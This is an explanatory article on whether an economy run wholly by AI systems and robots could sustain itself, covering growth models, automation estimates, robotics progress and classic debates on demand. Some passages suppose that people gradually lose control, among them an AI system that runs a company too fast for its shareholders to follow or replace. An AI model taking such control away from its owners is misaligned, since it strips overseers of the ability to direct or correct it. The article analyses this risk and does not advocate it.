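# An economy without people: could it last, and who would hold authority in it?

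## What would an economy without people be?

In a machine-only economy, AI systems and robots would do all the work and use all the output. No such economy exists. More than a century ago, economists argued about something close to it as an extreme case for testing whether production needs consumers. Since the 2010s, writers on the risks of AI have discussed it as a possible future. It raises economic questions, such as whether machines could make everything machines need and who would pay for it. It also raises questions about power, including who or what would decide what the economy makes and why others should accept those decisions.

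"An economy without people" can mean several things. People now take part in an economy as workers, consumers, owners and rulers, and they could stop filling one of these roles while keeping the others.

### Four roles, four steps

Because different arguments bear on different roles, it helps to number the losses.

1. People stop working. Machines take over manual jobs and also the inventing, selling and managing. People could still live well on dividends, pensions or public payments, as many retired people do now.
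2. People stop consuming. Living people cannot do this completely, but their purchases could shrink to a sliver of what the economy makes. They might still own all of it. A family that owned a vast robot works and put every dollar of income except the grocery money back into the business would be close to this position.
3. People stop owning. Title to factories, land and computer chips passes to machines, or to companies and funds with no human shareholders anywhere behind them. People could go on consuming if they received an allowance from the new owners.
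4. People stop ruling. Humans no longer make and enforce the laws under which everyone else works, buys and owns. A child who inherits an estate in trust is a small case of this: the child owns the estate and lives off it, and decides nothing.

The steps may not happen in the order they are numbered. A machine-only economy has by definition gone through steps 1 and 2, but it may not have gone through steps 3 and 4, so in principle people could still own it outright and have the power to shut it down.

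In *Economics in the Age of AI*, Kenta Ikeuchi, an economist at a Japanese government research institute, imagines a "fully automated society" that takes little more than the first step. Machines produce nearly all goods and services, and people buy them with a basic income. Land, energy and rare metals stay scarce, so prices are still needed. Ikeuchi expects that even if everyone has an income, a gap in power may remain between those who control the AI systems and robots and those who merely have access to them. He also objects to treating people only as consumers, since they would still want to create and explore. Such unpaid activity falls outside all four roles and could continue as long as people had the means to live.

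In practice the roles depend on one another. Wages pay for most households' spending, people buy houses and shares with savings from their wages, and governments depend on people to pay taxes and to staff their offices and armies. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) therefore argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that losing work would weaken people's hold on the other roles. They accept, however, that people might still benefit from growth through ownership or redistribution while labour's share of income falls towards zero. The four roles are logically separable, but how far people could lose one and keep the others is disputed.

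### What a battery factory sells, and to whom

Explaining what it would mean for consumers to vanish requires a few terms from national accounting. If a factory sells $100 million of batteries in a year and spends $60 million on intermediate goods, such as the lithium, nickel and electricity it uses up in making them, its value added is the remaining $40 million. That covers employees' pay, profit, interest, taxes and wear on equipment. Gross domestic product (GDP) is the sum of value added across a country, which the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, in a definition reprinted by the data site DatasetIQ, describes as the value of what the economy produces less the value of what it uses up in production. GDP also equals final spending by consumers, businesses and government, plus exports minus imports.

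A battery that goes into a new car is an intermediate good, and how the car counts depends on its buyer. If a family buys the car to get around, it is final consumption, meaning goods used up to satisfy someone's wants rather than to produce other goods. If a mining company buys the car to carry equipment, it is investment, meaning output used to replace or add to machines, buildings and other means of production. The battery factory's accounts are the same in both cases, and so is total GDP. Leaving government and trade aside, an economy that devotes 68 units of final output to consumption and 32 to investment has a GDP of 100, and so does an economy that devotes all 100 to investment.

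National accounts treat a worker's lunch as final consumption, even though it keeps the worker going, but treat the electricity that runs a robot as an intermediate good. Suppose a firm makes machines worth 100 with workers who earn 10 and spend it all on food. GDP is 110, the machines plus the food. If robots that use 10 of electricity replace the workers, the firm makes the same machines at the same running cost, but GDP falls to 100 because the price of the machines already includes the electricity. Some of the fall in consumption on the way to a machine-only economy would therefore be a change in classification. The rest would be a real loss, because food benefits the people who eat it as well as their employers.

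### How large the human part is now

Consumer spending made up 67.6 percent of US GDP in the third quarter of 2026, according to Marketplace's *Has the U.S. economy always been this reliant on consumer spending?* (2026). That was about $22.3 trillion at an annual rate, in the first estimate from the Bureau of Economic Analysis's *Personal Consumption Expenditures*.

The share rose from 74 percent in 1929 to 81.8 percent in 1932 because investment collapsed in the Depression, according to the annual series in the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Shares of gross domestic product*. In 1944, with rationing at home and the government buying for the war, it was below half. The share can thus be high in a time of misery and low during a full-scale national effort, and people were no less in charge in 1932 or 1944.

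Investment has recently grown faster than consumer spending. It added 3.74 percentage points to the 4.3 percent annual GDP growth rate in the third quarter of 2026, while consumer spending added 2.78, according to Advisor Perspectives' *An Inside Look at the Q3 2026 GDP Second Estimate*. Trade subtracted 3.21 points, partly because imports rose. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) likewise attributes the faster growth than in the previous quarter mainly to investment and an upturn in government spending. These figures cover only one quarter, and investment includes houses and shops as well as data centres. Most firms that invest still expect to have human customers eventually.

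The usual measure of people's role as workers is the labour share, the part of income that goes to pay. US wages and benefits were 49.6 percent of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). Gross domestic income is the total earned from production and in theory equals GDP. The labour share for the full year is on course to be below half for the first time since 1929, when it was 49.5 percent. It peaked at 58.4 percent in 1970 and fell to 51.9 percent by 2024, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Shares of gross domestic income*.

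Another official measure of labor's share is higher, at 52.8 percent for the second quarter of 2026, but it is also at a record low, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. The two measures differ partly because the Bureau's figure covers only nonfarm business, which leaves out farms, households and government (Mullin 2019, *Three Measures of Labor's Share*). They also treat the self-employed differently. A baker who owns the bakery earns income from both the work and the money invested in ovens, but the data show only the total. The Bureau has to assume how much of that total is pay and includes that part in its figure, while the 49.6 percent figure covers employees only.

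Employees receive 49.6 percent of gross domestic income, but owners of capital don't receive all the rest. ITIF, a technology policy think tank, points out that the total also includes the rent that statisticians impute to people who live in their own homes, along with some business transfers and government items. The Tax Foundation, which studies taxation, puts capital's share at no more than 31.7 percent of net income, even when it assigns all the income of the self-employed to capital. Pay can rise even as its share of income falls, if profits grow faster than wages. Employee pay had already fallen to 52.2 percent by 2014, before today's AI. Human work still earns about half of American income, but these figures don't show how much of the recent drop is due to machines taking over jobs.

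No comparable statistic exists for the other two roles. People own almost all productive wealth today, directly or through companies, pension funds and governments. Foundations and some universities have no shareholders, but human trustees run them.

### Where the idea comes from

The economic part of the idea goes back at least to the economist Mikhail Tugan-Baranovsky, who argued in the early 1900s that production could keep expanding while consumption shrank. Current worries about it owe much to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in *Superintelligence* (2014) described a society far richer and more intricate than ours, but with no conscious beings to benefit from it. He called it a Disneyland without children. A machine-only economy would fit that description only if none of its AI systems were conscious. If some of them could enjoy things, they would benefit from the economy, and part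 of what they used would count as final consumption.

Two years later the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2016), in *Ascended Economy?*, described how an ordinary business might come to run without people. He begins with a company that makes batteries for electric cars. Its inventor believes in technology, its workers have families to support, its chief executive wants a yacht and its shareholders are saving for retirement. A suburban mother buys one of the cars to drive her child to soccer practice. Then the company replaces the inventor with an algorithm that optimises battery design, the workers with robots and the chief executive with software that runs the business. Each change is good for profits. Next, a venture capital fund run by an algorithm replaces the human shareholders. Finally the car buyers disappear, and the batteries go into trucks that haul raw materials for other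 automated companies.

If this happened everywhere, Alexander writes, the economy would still show all the usual signs of growth. Companies could open mines, lay railways and build robots to sell to other companies that needed them, and the economy would be "vast, incredibly efficient, and utterly pointless". In this scenario, people go through steps 1, 3 and 2, in that order. Alexander's example for step 4 is a ride-hailing app that takes payment in cryptocurrency and offers a bounty to anyone who lends it computing power. A government could arrest the programmer, but it would have to arrest every driver and passenger to stop the service.

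Alexander doubted parts of this himself. The first companies in history had to sell to people, he reasons, and the next ones to companies that sold to people, so every chain of customers should end in a human being, as should every chain of shareholders. He could see exceptions. A hundred layers of suppliers, each slightly out of line with the one it serves, might end up far from anything a person wants. A steel company and a mining-robot company might also accidentally form a closed loop, in which each sells to the other and needs no other customer. His historical argument explains how companies began, but it leaves open whether they could later find other customers. The AI researcher Andrew Critch's "production web", a story of companies that automate and come to trade mainly with one another, depends on that possibility. Alexander predicted that superintelligent AI would probably upset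 everything before such an economy had time to form.

### Three meanings of "stable"

Alexander's description of the steel and robot loop as stable combines three separate claims, which an example with invented numbers can help distinguish. Suppose a mining robot lasts one year, digs enough ore for 10 tonnes of steel, and takes 8 tonnes to build. Ten robots then yield 100 tonnes, enough for twelve new robots with 4 tonnes left over. If each company can afford the other's price, the loop is self-sustaining, meaning it can reproduce itself materially and financially from one year to the next.

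The arrangement may still not be competitively stable. Competitive stability requires that no firm or state gains by leaving and that no rival that works differently displaces the arrangement. If a carmaker with human customers offers more for steel than the robot company can pay, the steel company gains by selling to the carmaker, and the loop runs short of robots. A rival whose robots each need only 5 tonnes of steel would expand faster and could outbid the original two companies for mining sites.

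The third claim is that the loop is durable, meaning it can survive shocks, internal failures and attempts to reverse it. If the mine flooded for a year and there was no steel in store, all ten robots would wear out with nothing to replace them, even though the loop had been self-sustaining and had no rivals. An economy could also be durable without being competitively stable, for example if one state banned every alternative and had the power to enforce the ban.

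The same distinctions apply to plans for keeping people in the economy. A country that reserved half of all jobs for humans could feed and equip itself indefinitely but still lose its markets to foreign firms without such a rule. Similarly, Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that insist on close human oversight to fall behind those that hand decisions to AI.

### Two meanings of "authority"

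The question of who would hold authority in a machine-only economy covers both control and legitimate authority. Control is the actual power to direct, stop or replace those who run something. Legitimate authority is a right to direct others that gives them a reason to obey, whether or not they can be forced to. Either can exist without the other, since a hijacker controls an aircraft without any right to, and a government in exile may have every right to rule a country it does not control.

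Step 4 therefore covers two losses, and one could come well before the other. Suppose the law still names a million people as shareholders of the battery company, but the AI system that runs it works too fast for anyone to follow, and nobody could replace it without halting production. The shareholders keep their legal right to give orders, and perhaps a moral right too, but the AI system has most of the control. Its skill at making batteries does not by itself give anyone a duty to obey it.

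## Can machines keep producing machines without human labour?

A machine-only economy must supply all its own inputs, a condition called closure. It can use ore and sunlight if machines can collect them, but it does not meet the condition if it needs even one human electrician. Whether machines could achieve closure, and how fast they would multiply, depends on materials, energy and skill. Who would buy the output is a separate question.

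### A loop of steel and robots

In another version of the loop of steel and mining robots, the robots last longer than a year. Each robot mines enough ore for 3 tonnes of steel a year, building a new robot takes 10 tonnes, and 10 percent of robots wear out each year. In a year, a hundred robots mine enough ore for 300 tonnes of steel, which makes 30 new robots. Ten old ones wear out, so the stock rises to 120. A year later it is 144. The stock grows 20 percent a year and doubles in a little under four years.

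The growth rate is the number of new robots that each robot supplies steel for in a year (3 ÷ 10, or 30 percent) minus the 10 percent that wear out. If each robot mined only 1 tonne, a hundred robots would supply just enough steel for ten replacements, and the number of robots would stay constant. Below 1 tonne, it would shrink, however large it was at the start. A closed loop, which makes all its own inputs, can therefore still run down. Durability matters as much as output. If a third of the robots broke down each year, the original loop would shrink by about 3 percent a year even though each robot still mined 3 tonnes.

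### One input that only people can make

Suppose each new robot also needs a control unit, and the few people who know how to make them can make only 50 a year. At first this changes nothing, since the loop needs only 30 units in its first year. By the fourth year the stock has reached 173 robots, and there is enough steel for 52 new ones but control units for only 50. From then on, the loop each year gains 50 robots and loses a tenth of its stock. Growth slows to 10 percent when there are 250 robots and stops at 500, when the 50 new robots replace the 50 that wear out.

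The price of the control units does not affect this ceiling. Even if they made up only 1 percent of a robot's cost, extra steel would be useless without them. If robots lasted twice as long, the ceiling would double to 1,000. Machines would have to make the control units to remove the ceiling.

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Damon Binder (2026), a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, argues that such ceilings would be high. By his calculation, if people still had to do one task in 20, workers replaced by machines elsewhere could move to that task, and production could grow 20-fold before it ran short of them. At one doubling a year, that would take a little over four years, and by then he expects machines to have learned the task. The calculation assumes that all tasks need similar amounts of labour and that displaced workers can learn the one that remains. It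 fails for the control units, because the ceiling there depends on how many people have a rare skill that displaced workers could not learn quickly.

### Von Neumann's growth rate

A real economy has thousands of goods and several ways of making most of them. The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to find the growth rate of such an economy in a paper he first presented at Princeton in 1932. The English version, *A Model of General Economic Equilibrium* (von Neumann, 1945), describes each production process by the goods it uses up in a year and the goods it yields. It assumes that doubling the inputs doubles the outputs, that labour and natural resources can expand without limit, and that people reinvest all income beyond the necessities of life.

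Let process *i* use a quantity *a(i,j)* of good *j* and yield *b(i,j)*, and let *x(i)* be the scale at which it runs. The whole economy can grow by a factor α each year if, for every good *j*,

α × (sum over *i* of *a(i,j)* × *x(i)*) ≤ (sum over *i* of *b(i,j)* × *x(i)*).

This year's output of each good has to cover next year's needs, which are α times this year's. An α of 1.2 means growth of 20 percent. The largest α that any choice of scales can achieve gives the von Neumann growth rate, the fastest steady rate at which an economy can grow when it reinvests all its output.

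This model treats a worker's food as an input, like fuel, so replacing workers with robots changes the entries but not the method. The model also assumes that the workforce can grow without limit. No economy of the 1930s could do this, but the assumption is more plausible for an automated economy, which could build more workers.

When there is one process for each good, the growth factor is what mathematicians call an eigenvalue. The steel loop shows what this means if a year passes between mining the steel and finishing the robot:

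- robots next year = 0.9 × robots now + 0.1 × tonnes of steel now
- tonnes of steel next year = 3 × robots now

A loop that starts with 100 robots and 259 tonnes of steel has 116 robots and 300 tonnes a year later. Both grow by 16 percent, so their ratio stays the same, whereas most starting mixes change their proportions from year to year. A mix that keeps its proportions is an eigenvector, and the factor by which it grows, here 1.16, is its eigenvalue. No other mix can sustain faster growth, and other mixes drift towards this one. A loop that starts with 100 robots and no steel shrinks to 90 robots in its first year, but by its fourth it is growing by about 16 percent. The one-year delay lowers the loop's growth by 4 percentage points. With hundreds of connected industries, one mix of outputs still grows fastest.

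Von Neumann also proved that the interest rate equals the growth rate. In the original loop, without the delay, a robot is worth the 10 tonnes of steel that go into it. Its owner receives 3 tonnes a year and sets aside 1 tonne for wear, which leaves a return of 2 tonnes, or 20 percent. If loans cost 15 percent, everyone would borrow to build robots, which would drive the rate up. If they cost 25 percent, nobody would borrow and the rate would fall. Interest settles at 20 percent, and the stock of robots grows at the same rate because owners turn their whole return into new robots.

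Growth falls below the interest rate as soon as owners consume any of their return. If they spent half of it on themselves, the stock would grow by 10 percent while interest stayed at 20 percent. The HET Website's *Von Neumann System* derives the general rule that growth equals the interest rate times the share of profits that owners save. This rule is also relevant to whether people could keep owning an economy that reinvests nearly everything.

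### An estimate from American industry

Binder applied von Neumann's method to US data in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Part 1 (2026). He used the government's input-output tables for 2017, which list how many dollars of steel, electricity and other inputs each of 398 industries buys per dollar of output. He added estimates of the equipment and buildings each industry uses and how fast they wear out, set household consumption and exports to zero, and calculated the largest eigenvalue. He assumed that machines could do all the work but that production methods otherwise stayed the same.

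If machine labour cost nothing and plants ran for as many hours as they do now, the economy could grow at a continuously compounded rate of 0.61 a year. Output would rise by about 84 percent in a year and double in 1.1 years. Binder then added complications one at a time. Each row of the table adds one to those above it and gives the resulting growth rate, with the doubling time in brackets.

| Complication | Plants run as they do now | Plants run round the clock, with maintenance stops |
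|---|---|---|
| None (free labour) | 0.61 (1.1 years) | 0.85 (0.8 years) |
| Robots and computing cost money | 0.56 (1.2 years) | 0.79 (0.9 years) |
| Mining and fuel need twice the capital | 0.51 (1.4 years) | 0.70 (1.0 years) |
| Construction and delivery take time | 0.45 (1.5 years) | 0.59 (1.2 years) |
| People consume part of the output | 0.23 (3.0 years) | 0.32 (2.2 years) |

A machine-only economy would skip the last row, since nobody in it consumes.

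**Robots and computing.** Binder assumes that a $30,000 robot body working almost continuously replaces about four full-time workers, and that a $425,000 server, including its share of the data centre, replaces about 130. If both cost ten times as much and plants ran as they do now, the growth rate would fall to 0.33 a year. Output would still double in just over two years, because robots and data centres make up only about 2 percent of output in his central case. However, no humanoid robot on sale today can do the work of four people, and his computing figure rests on an estimate of the brain's processing power with a plausible range of four orders of magnitude, so a tenfold increase may not cover the worst case.

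As an economy grows, it has to mine poorer ores. The copper ore mined in 1900 was about 2 percent metal, compared with about 0.5 percent today. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, so an economy with twice as much capital would need roughly as much copper again as people have mined in all of history. Binder estimates that this would lower the ore grade to 0.37 percent. In an economy ten times today's size, the grade would be near 0.15 percent, close to the point where copper atoms sit inside ordinary rock and freeing them takes at least a hundred times more energy. He expects aluminium to replace copper in most electrical uses before then. In his model, realistic depletion of metals lowers the growth rate by only about 0.02.

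**Energy.** Oil is a tighter limit. Enough new capital to quadruple the economy would nearly exhaust oil reserves. If oil and gas extraction needed five times as much capital, growth with plants running round the clock would fall from 0.79 to 0.58. At costs projected for 2030, an all-electric economy would grow at 0.50 with nuclear power or 0.45 with solar panels and four hours of battery storage. Binder has since agreed, in a discussion of *AI Industrial Takeoff Part 1*, that four hours of storage is not enough. Both growth rates are well below the table's 0.70, which allows only for a doubling of capital costs in mining and fuel. The table's lower rows would therefore be too optimistic for a fast-growing economy that gave up fossil fuels.

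A half-finished factory produces nothing, and this delay slows growth more when everything else is growing fast. Tesla built its Shanghai plant in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years. The rates in the table are based on the assumption that capital is tied up for an average of six months in construction and one month in equipment delivery. If buildings tied up capital for two years, that delay alone would cut the round-the-clock rate from 0.79 to 0.49.

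In the fastest-growing economy, construction would rise from 4.7 to 19.5 percent of output, machinery from 1.1 to 17.1 percent, and basic metals from 0.6 to 6.7 percent. Vehicles, metal products and electronics would also expand several-fold, while most services would shrink as a share. These shares use current prices, which would change a great deal. Still, the shift means that machines would have to master fewer jobs. Binder points out that whether AI can replace lawyers or babysitters does not affect how fast such an economy could grow.

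Other calculations give results in the same range. Binder found rates from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France, using coarser data and leaving out Ireland and the United Kingdom, whose figures he considers unreliable. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar (2025) used different methods and tentatively estimated that self-replicating robots could double in number in about a year. The world's stock of robots last took six years to double. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3*, Binder examines how much faster growth could be if firms redesigned production around cheap machine labour. The agreement among these estimates is some evidence that the arithmetic is sound, but not that machines can do the work, which all of them assume.

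### From today's industries to fast growth

Like the steel loop that starts with the wrong mix, the United States now has plenty of shops, houses and hospitals but few of the industries that make machines. In *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 2*, Binder uses a model with 71 industries to estimate how long it would take to change this. In the model, a planner chooses what to invest in but must never let people's consumption fall below its present level.

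Output of machinery and metals doubles within months, because the country makes so little of them compared with what fast growth requires. Energy takes longest, since power plants need a lot of capital and the industry is already large. With plants running as they do now and no construction delays, energy output doubles after 4.3 years and again less than two years later. Running plants round the clock speeds this up and construction delays slow it down, so in Binder's most plausible cases the first doubling also takes about four to five years. In one model run, the number of robots passes 20 million in about the fourth year.

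Growth depends less on saving than one might expect. If plants ran round the clock and construction had no delays, energy output would double in under six years even with 80 percent of income going to consumption. Above a savings rate of about 70 percent, extra saving hardly speeds growth, because the industries that make machines cannot expand any faster. The main weakness is that Binder starts counting when machines can already do every job. He also gives investment decisions to a planner with perfect foresight, and firms that had to discover which factories to build would probably take longer.

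### What industry averages can hide

An input-output table gives the average purchases of a whole industry in dollars. A control unit that accounts for 1 percent of a robot's cost would barely show up in it, and a growth rate calculated from the table would still be close to 20 percent, even though growth would actually stop at 500 robots. Binder's model also treats the United States as a closed economy, so it counts an advanced chip from Taiwan as the product of an average American semiconductor plant.

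Engineers ran into this problem in 1980, when a NASA summer study proposed landing a 100-ton "seed" factory on the Moon to build copies of itself from lunar soil (*Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, eds. Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982). The team asked whether the factory could obtain all its own materials and energy and direct its own work. It would have to make every part it needed, in sufficient numbers and fast enough. A missing part might call for a new machine, which would need new parts of its own.

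Earlier studies of space manufacturing had concluded that a factory could supply 90 to 96 percent of what it needed. Engineers called the rest "vitamin parts", which were light but hard to make, such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. The NASA team found a similar pattern in raw materials. A factory could meet more than 90 percent of its needs by processing between 2 and 14 kilograms of lunar soil for each kilogram of product. To meet all of its needs, it would have to process 45 kilograms if it used only 18 chemical elements, and nearly 3,000 if it used the 84 elements of American industry. The team concluded that full closure was possible in principle but that importing the last few percent might make more sense in the near term.

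One factory can rely on imports, but they become a burden as factories multiply. If 5 percent of each 100-ton factory came from Earth, the first copy would need 5 tons of imports. After ten doublings there would be 1,024 factories, and the next doubling would need 5,120 tons. The world economy already makes everything it needs, including ball bearings and microchips, but only with people as part of it. Nobody in the NASA study knew how small a self-sufficient economy of machines could be.

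In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organisation METR, asked when there will be a self-sufficient AI population, one that could keep making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. Its robots would have to maintain power plants and buildings, mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, make chips from them and find substitutes for materials that ran out. Cotra's test is easier to meet than Binder's scenario because it does not require the economy to double every year. But the robots would already have to be in place throughout the supply chain, and AI systems capable of running such robots would not be enough. She thinks a self-sufficient AI population is more likely than not within ten years and possible within five.

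Timothy B. Lee, who writes the newsletter *Understanding AI*, puts the chance of this happening within 20 years at less than 10 percent. His median guess is 50 years. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a published debate with Cotra, he emphasises tacit knowledge, the know-how that skilled workers have but never wrote down. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left behind the machines and textbooks, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the chip plants. Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI systems on those jobs because automating them is profitable, and that more capable systems could learn the rest by trial and error. Her reply is most convincing for chip plants, where demand exceeds supply. The incentive to automate is weaker for the many small suppliers of obscure components, and there she relies on the arrival of robots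 that can learn almost any physical task.

Lee also worries about repair. A human body works for decades and heals its own cuts, whereas a robot with an elbow motor that fails every week would be too expensive to use. In the steel loop, failures that frequent would mean a wear rate high enough to shrink the stock. Binder argues that hardware is not the obstacle. People have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, and amputees farm and weld with simple split hooks. These examples are good evidence that crude hands can do skilled work under competent control, but much weaker evidence about durability, because people maintained the arms and hooks.

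Lee expects specialised machines to take over 95 to 99 percent of many jobs while people do the rest, often in scattered places such as a mine in Chile or a crawl space full of cables. The economy could still grow fast for a long time. By Binder's reasoning, if people did only 1 percent of the work, production could grow up to a hundredfold with the same workforce, provided they could do the work and get to where it was. But this would not be closure, because the economy would still depend on that 1 percent and would run down if the people left.

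### How close machines are in late 2026

AI systems are improving quickly at long tasks on a computer. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) gives METR's latest estimates of "time horizons". An AI system's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the system completes half the time. METR's original tests showed the horizon doubling every four months. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the new tests include much longer tasks and that some abilities are still improving exponentially. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), by the pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler, tests how much these results depend on uncertain measurements of human working times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent,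 but the horizons themselves could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3.

AI systems have progressed less evenly on work that needs judgement. METR also asked AI systems to design new tests for AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. The results of much industrial work are easy to check, such as whether a chip works, and this should help AI systems learn it. But a plant manager choosing between two ways to fix an unfamiliar fault may not find out for months which was better.

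Robots are further behind. About five million of them work in factories, according to Euronews' *Five million robots now work in factories as humanoid hype is tested* (2026), but traditional industrial arms can only repeat preprogrammed motions. The more flexible humanoid robots are still rare. Manufacturers shipped more than 16,000 in the third quarter of 2026 and more than 38,000 so far this year, according to Counterpoint Research figures cited in HumanoidMegaHub's *The global humanoid robot index*. Theme parks, shops and other public venues accounted for most of the growth. Sellers (2026) writes in *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs* that shipments have quadrupled this year, but that most of the machines are in laboratories and showrooms.

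Production capacity is growing, but customers are more cautious. In September the Chinese company UBTECH opened a plant designed to build more than 10,000 humanoid and wheeled robots a year, according to Le Fil Robotique's *UBTECH met en service la super usine intelligente de robots humanoïdes* (2026). The logistics company GXO plans to put up to 1,000 humanoids in its warehouses over four years, but only if trials succeed, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026). The 20 million robots in Binder's transition model are more than 500 times the number manufacturers have shipped this year.

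The robots are also unreliable in unfamiliar surroundings. The American company Figure tested its humanoids in 30 homes that were new to them, where they had to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) reports that they completed 56 percent of the trials, compared with 9 percent for a version trained without Figure's data on human behaviour. Better training alone produced this large improvement, which supports Cotra's view that robots' brains hold them back more than their bodies do. But robots that failed nearly half of these household trials are far from ready to maintain a power station by themselves.

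The most direct way to measure how much machines still rely on human labour would be to count the people AI systems depend on. Cotra guesses that the number is in the tens of millions today, and would like someone to map the whole supply chain and track the number as it falls. Lee thinks AI could make all of a society's high-level decisions a decade or more before robots could do all the physical work at a reasonable cost. In the meantime, people would carry out physical tasks on the AI's instructions.

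## Who buys the output if people do not?

Firms have to sell what they make, and most of it today ends up with people. *Who's Gonna Buy All the AI Stuff?*, a column on Senator Bernie Sanders's website, raises a common worry about where demand for AI will come from once most people cannot afford it. The writer complains that the heads of the AI companies have not offered an answer.

This worry combines two questions. The first is whether an economy in which nobody consumes anything could have a buyer for everything it makes. The second is whether falling human spending would cause a slump long before the economy reached that point. An economy might work well both with human customers and without them, but still break down during the transition.

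### An economy that makes only machines

In a hypothetical economy, machines and buildings are worth 300, output is 100 a year, and a tenth of the capital wears out each year. Workers earn 60 and spend it all. Owners earn 40, spend 10 on themselves and use 30 to replace what has worn out. Consumption is 70 and investment is 30, roughly the American proportions, and the economy stays the same size.

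Now machines take over all the work, and the owners receive the whole 100 but stop buying anything for themselves. If they spend it all on machines and buildings, consumption is 0, investment is 100, and firms sell as much as before. Of that 100, 30 replaces worn-out capital and 70 adds new capital. The next year the economy has capital of 370 and, if capital stays equally productive, makes 123. The owners have to buy all 123, and about 23 percent more each year after that. Because the economy reinvests everything, 23 percent is its von Neumann growth rate.

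An economy without consumers can therefore sell all its output, but only if the owners keep buying. If they spent 60 of their income of 100 and left the rest in the bank, and nobody borrowed it, firms would have 40 of unsold goods and would cut production. The national accounts would still balance, because statisticians count unsold goods as investment in inventories. Recorded spending equals output in both slumps and booms, so this equality cannot be used to predict which will occur.

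The example also leaves out a large change in what the economy makes. Bakeries and clothing factories would have to close, while machine makers more than tripled their output. Growth could not continue forever either, because each extra machine would add less output as land and ore ran short. It might stop when, say, capital of 2,000 produced 200 a year and all 200 went to replacing worn-out capital. The economy would still balance, but it would produce only enough to maintain itself.

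### Tugan-Baranovsky's last worker

Mikhail Tugan-Baranovsky reached much the same answer in 1905. Bukharin (1925), in *Imperialism and the Accumulation of Capital*, quotes the passage at length to attack it. Tugan-Baranovsky imagined that machines had replaced every worker except one, who ran all the machinery and used it to make new machines, along with consumer goods for the capitalists. The working class would be gone, but industry would still sell everything it made. If the capitalists then chose to consume less and invest more, the economy would produce coal and iron in order to produce more coal and iron, until the minerals ran out. He admitted this might look like "utter nonsense" but insisted it was true.

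Tugan-Baranovsky started from a table in Karl Marx's *Capital* that divides industry into two departments, one making means of production and the other making consumer goods. Each department buys from the other, and if their sizes are in the right proportion, they can sell all their output. Tugan-Baranovsky argued that a firm's output gives it the means to buy something else, so total demand keeps up with total output as long as firms make goods in the right proportions. When a machine replaces a worker, demand for bread falls, but demand for machines, fuel and lubricating oil rises to make up for it. He thought crises came from wrong proportions, such as too much iron for the available coal, and never from low consumption as such.

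In *The Accumulation of Capital* (1913), Rosa Luxemburg objected that Tugan-Baranovsky had assumed what he needed to prove. She wrote that his whole case was Marx's table with different figures. When the English economist J. A. Hobson argued that too much saving would leave goods unsold, Tugan-Baranovsky replied that no unsold goods appeared in the table. Luxemburg remarked that such accumulation could go on for as long as the ink and paper lasted. Tugan-Baranovsky chose figures that make the columns add up, but nothing in the table explains why the owner of a coal mine would want next year's iron.

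One consistent example is enough to show that something is possible, and the table provides one. Von Neumann's model later did the same for any number of goods, with prices at which every process in use breaks even after paying interest. But both assume that owners reinvest, so Luxemburg's objection still holds against anyone who uses them to predict what real owners will do.

Tugan-Baranovsky's one piece of real-world evidence was that in every industrial country, the industries that made means of production were growing faster than those that made consumer goods. He concluded that production was becoming an end in itself. Luxemburg quotes the reply of another Marxist, Karl Kautsky, who observed that a peasant household once grew its own flax and made its own linen. By Kautsky's time, hundreds of firms contributed to a single shirt, including the makers of the rails and steam engines that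 carried the cotton, but the shirt was still for someone to wear. Likewise, the recent surge in American investment does not show that the final customers are no longer people.

### Impossible or only pointless?

Nikolai Bukharin, a leading Soviet economist, thought Luxemburg and Tugan-Baranovsky had made opposite mistakes. Luxemburg believed that a purely capitalist economy could never sell all its growing output. Bukharin thought it could, though with crises along the way. Against Tugan-Baranovsky, he argued that production is a chain in which mines supply foundries, foundries supply machine shops, machine shops supply textile mills, and the mills make cloth for people to wear. Each machine has a particular use, so a country that builds more looms will soon have more cloth. If nobody can buy the cloth, the collapse will spread back along the chain to the mines.

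This is a good argument about an economy that keeps building looms, but it does not apply if the machine shops switch to making mining equipment, because then no extra cloth appears. Bukharin considered this case too. If coal and iron served only to make more coal and iron, he wrote, the activity would have no connection with human consumption, and ordering the last worker to do it would have the same economic importance as ordering him to spit at the ceiling all day. But he conceded that such a loop could never suffer from general overproduction, because too much iron would mean too little coal. So even a hostile critic of the loop agreed that it could sell its own output, apart from temporary mismatches.

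Bukharin had one more argument. If correct, it would show that an economy without consumers is impossible. Tugan-Baranovsky also accepted the theory that means of production get their value from the consumer goods they eventually become. On that theory, coal that never helps to make bread, boots or any other consumer good is worth nothing. If no consumer goods were ever made, nothing would have value and nobody could trade. Bukharin was right that Tugan-Baranovsky's two positions conflict, but the theory of value is the one that fails. In the loop of steel and robots, a robot is worth the steel that goes into it, whether or not anyone ever consumes what it helps to make. The loop has relative prices and a rate of return, which is all that trade requires.

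None of these objections shows that an economy without consumers is impossible. Luxemburg's shows that it would not come about automatically. Bukharin's shows that it would be pointless for people, and perhaps that it should not be called an economy. *The Robot Economy* (2018) likewise defines an economy as the services and means that satisfy human needs. That definition excludes a machine-only system, but it would not prevent one from operating.

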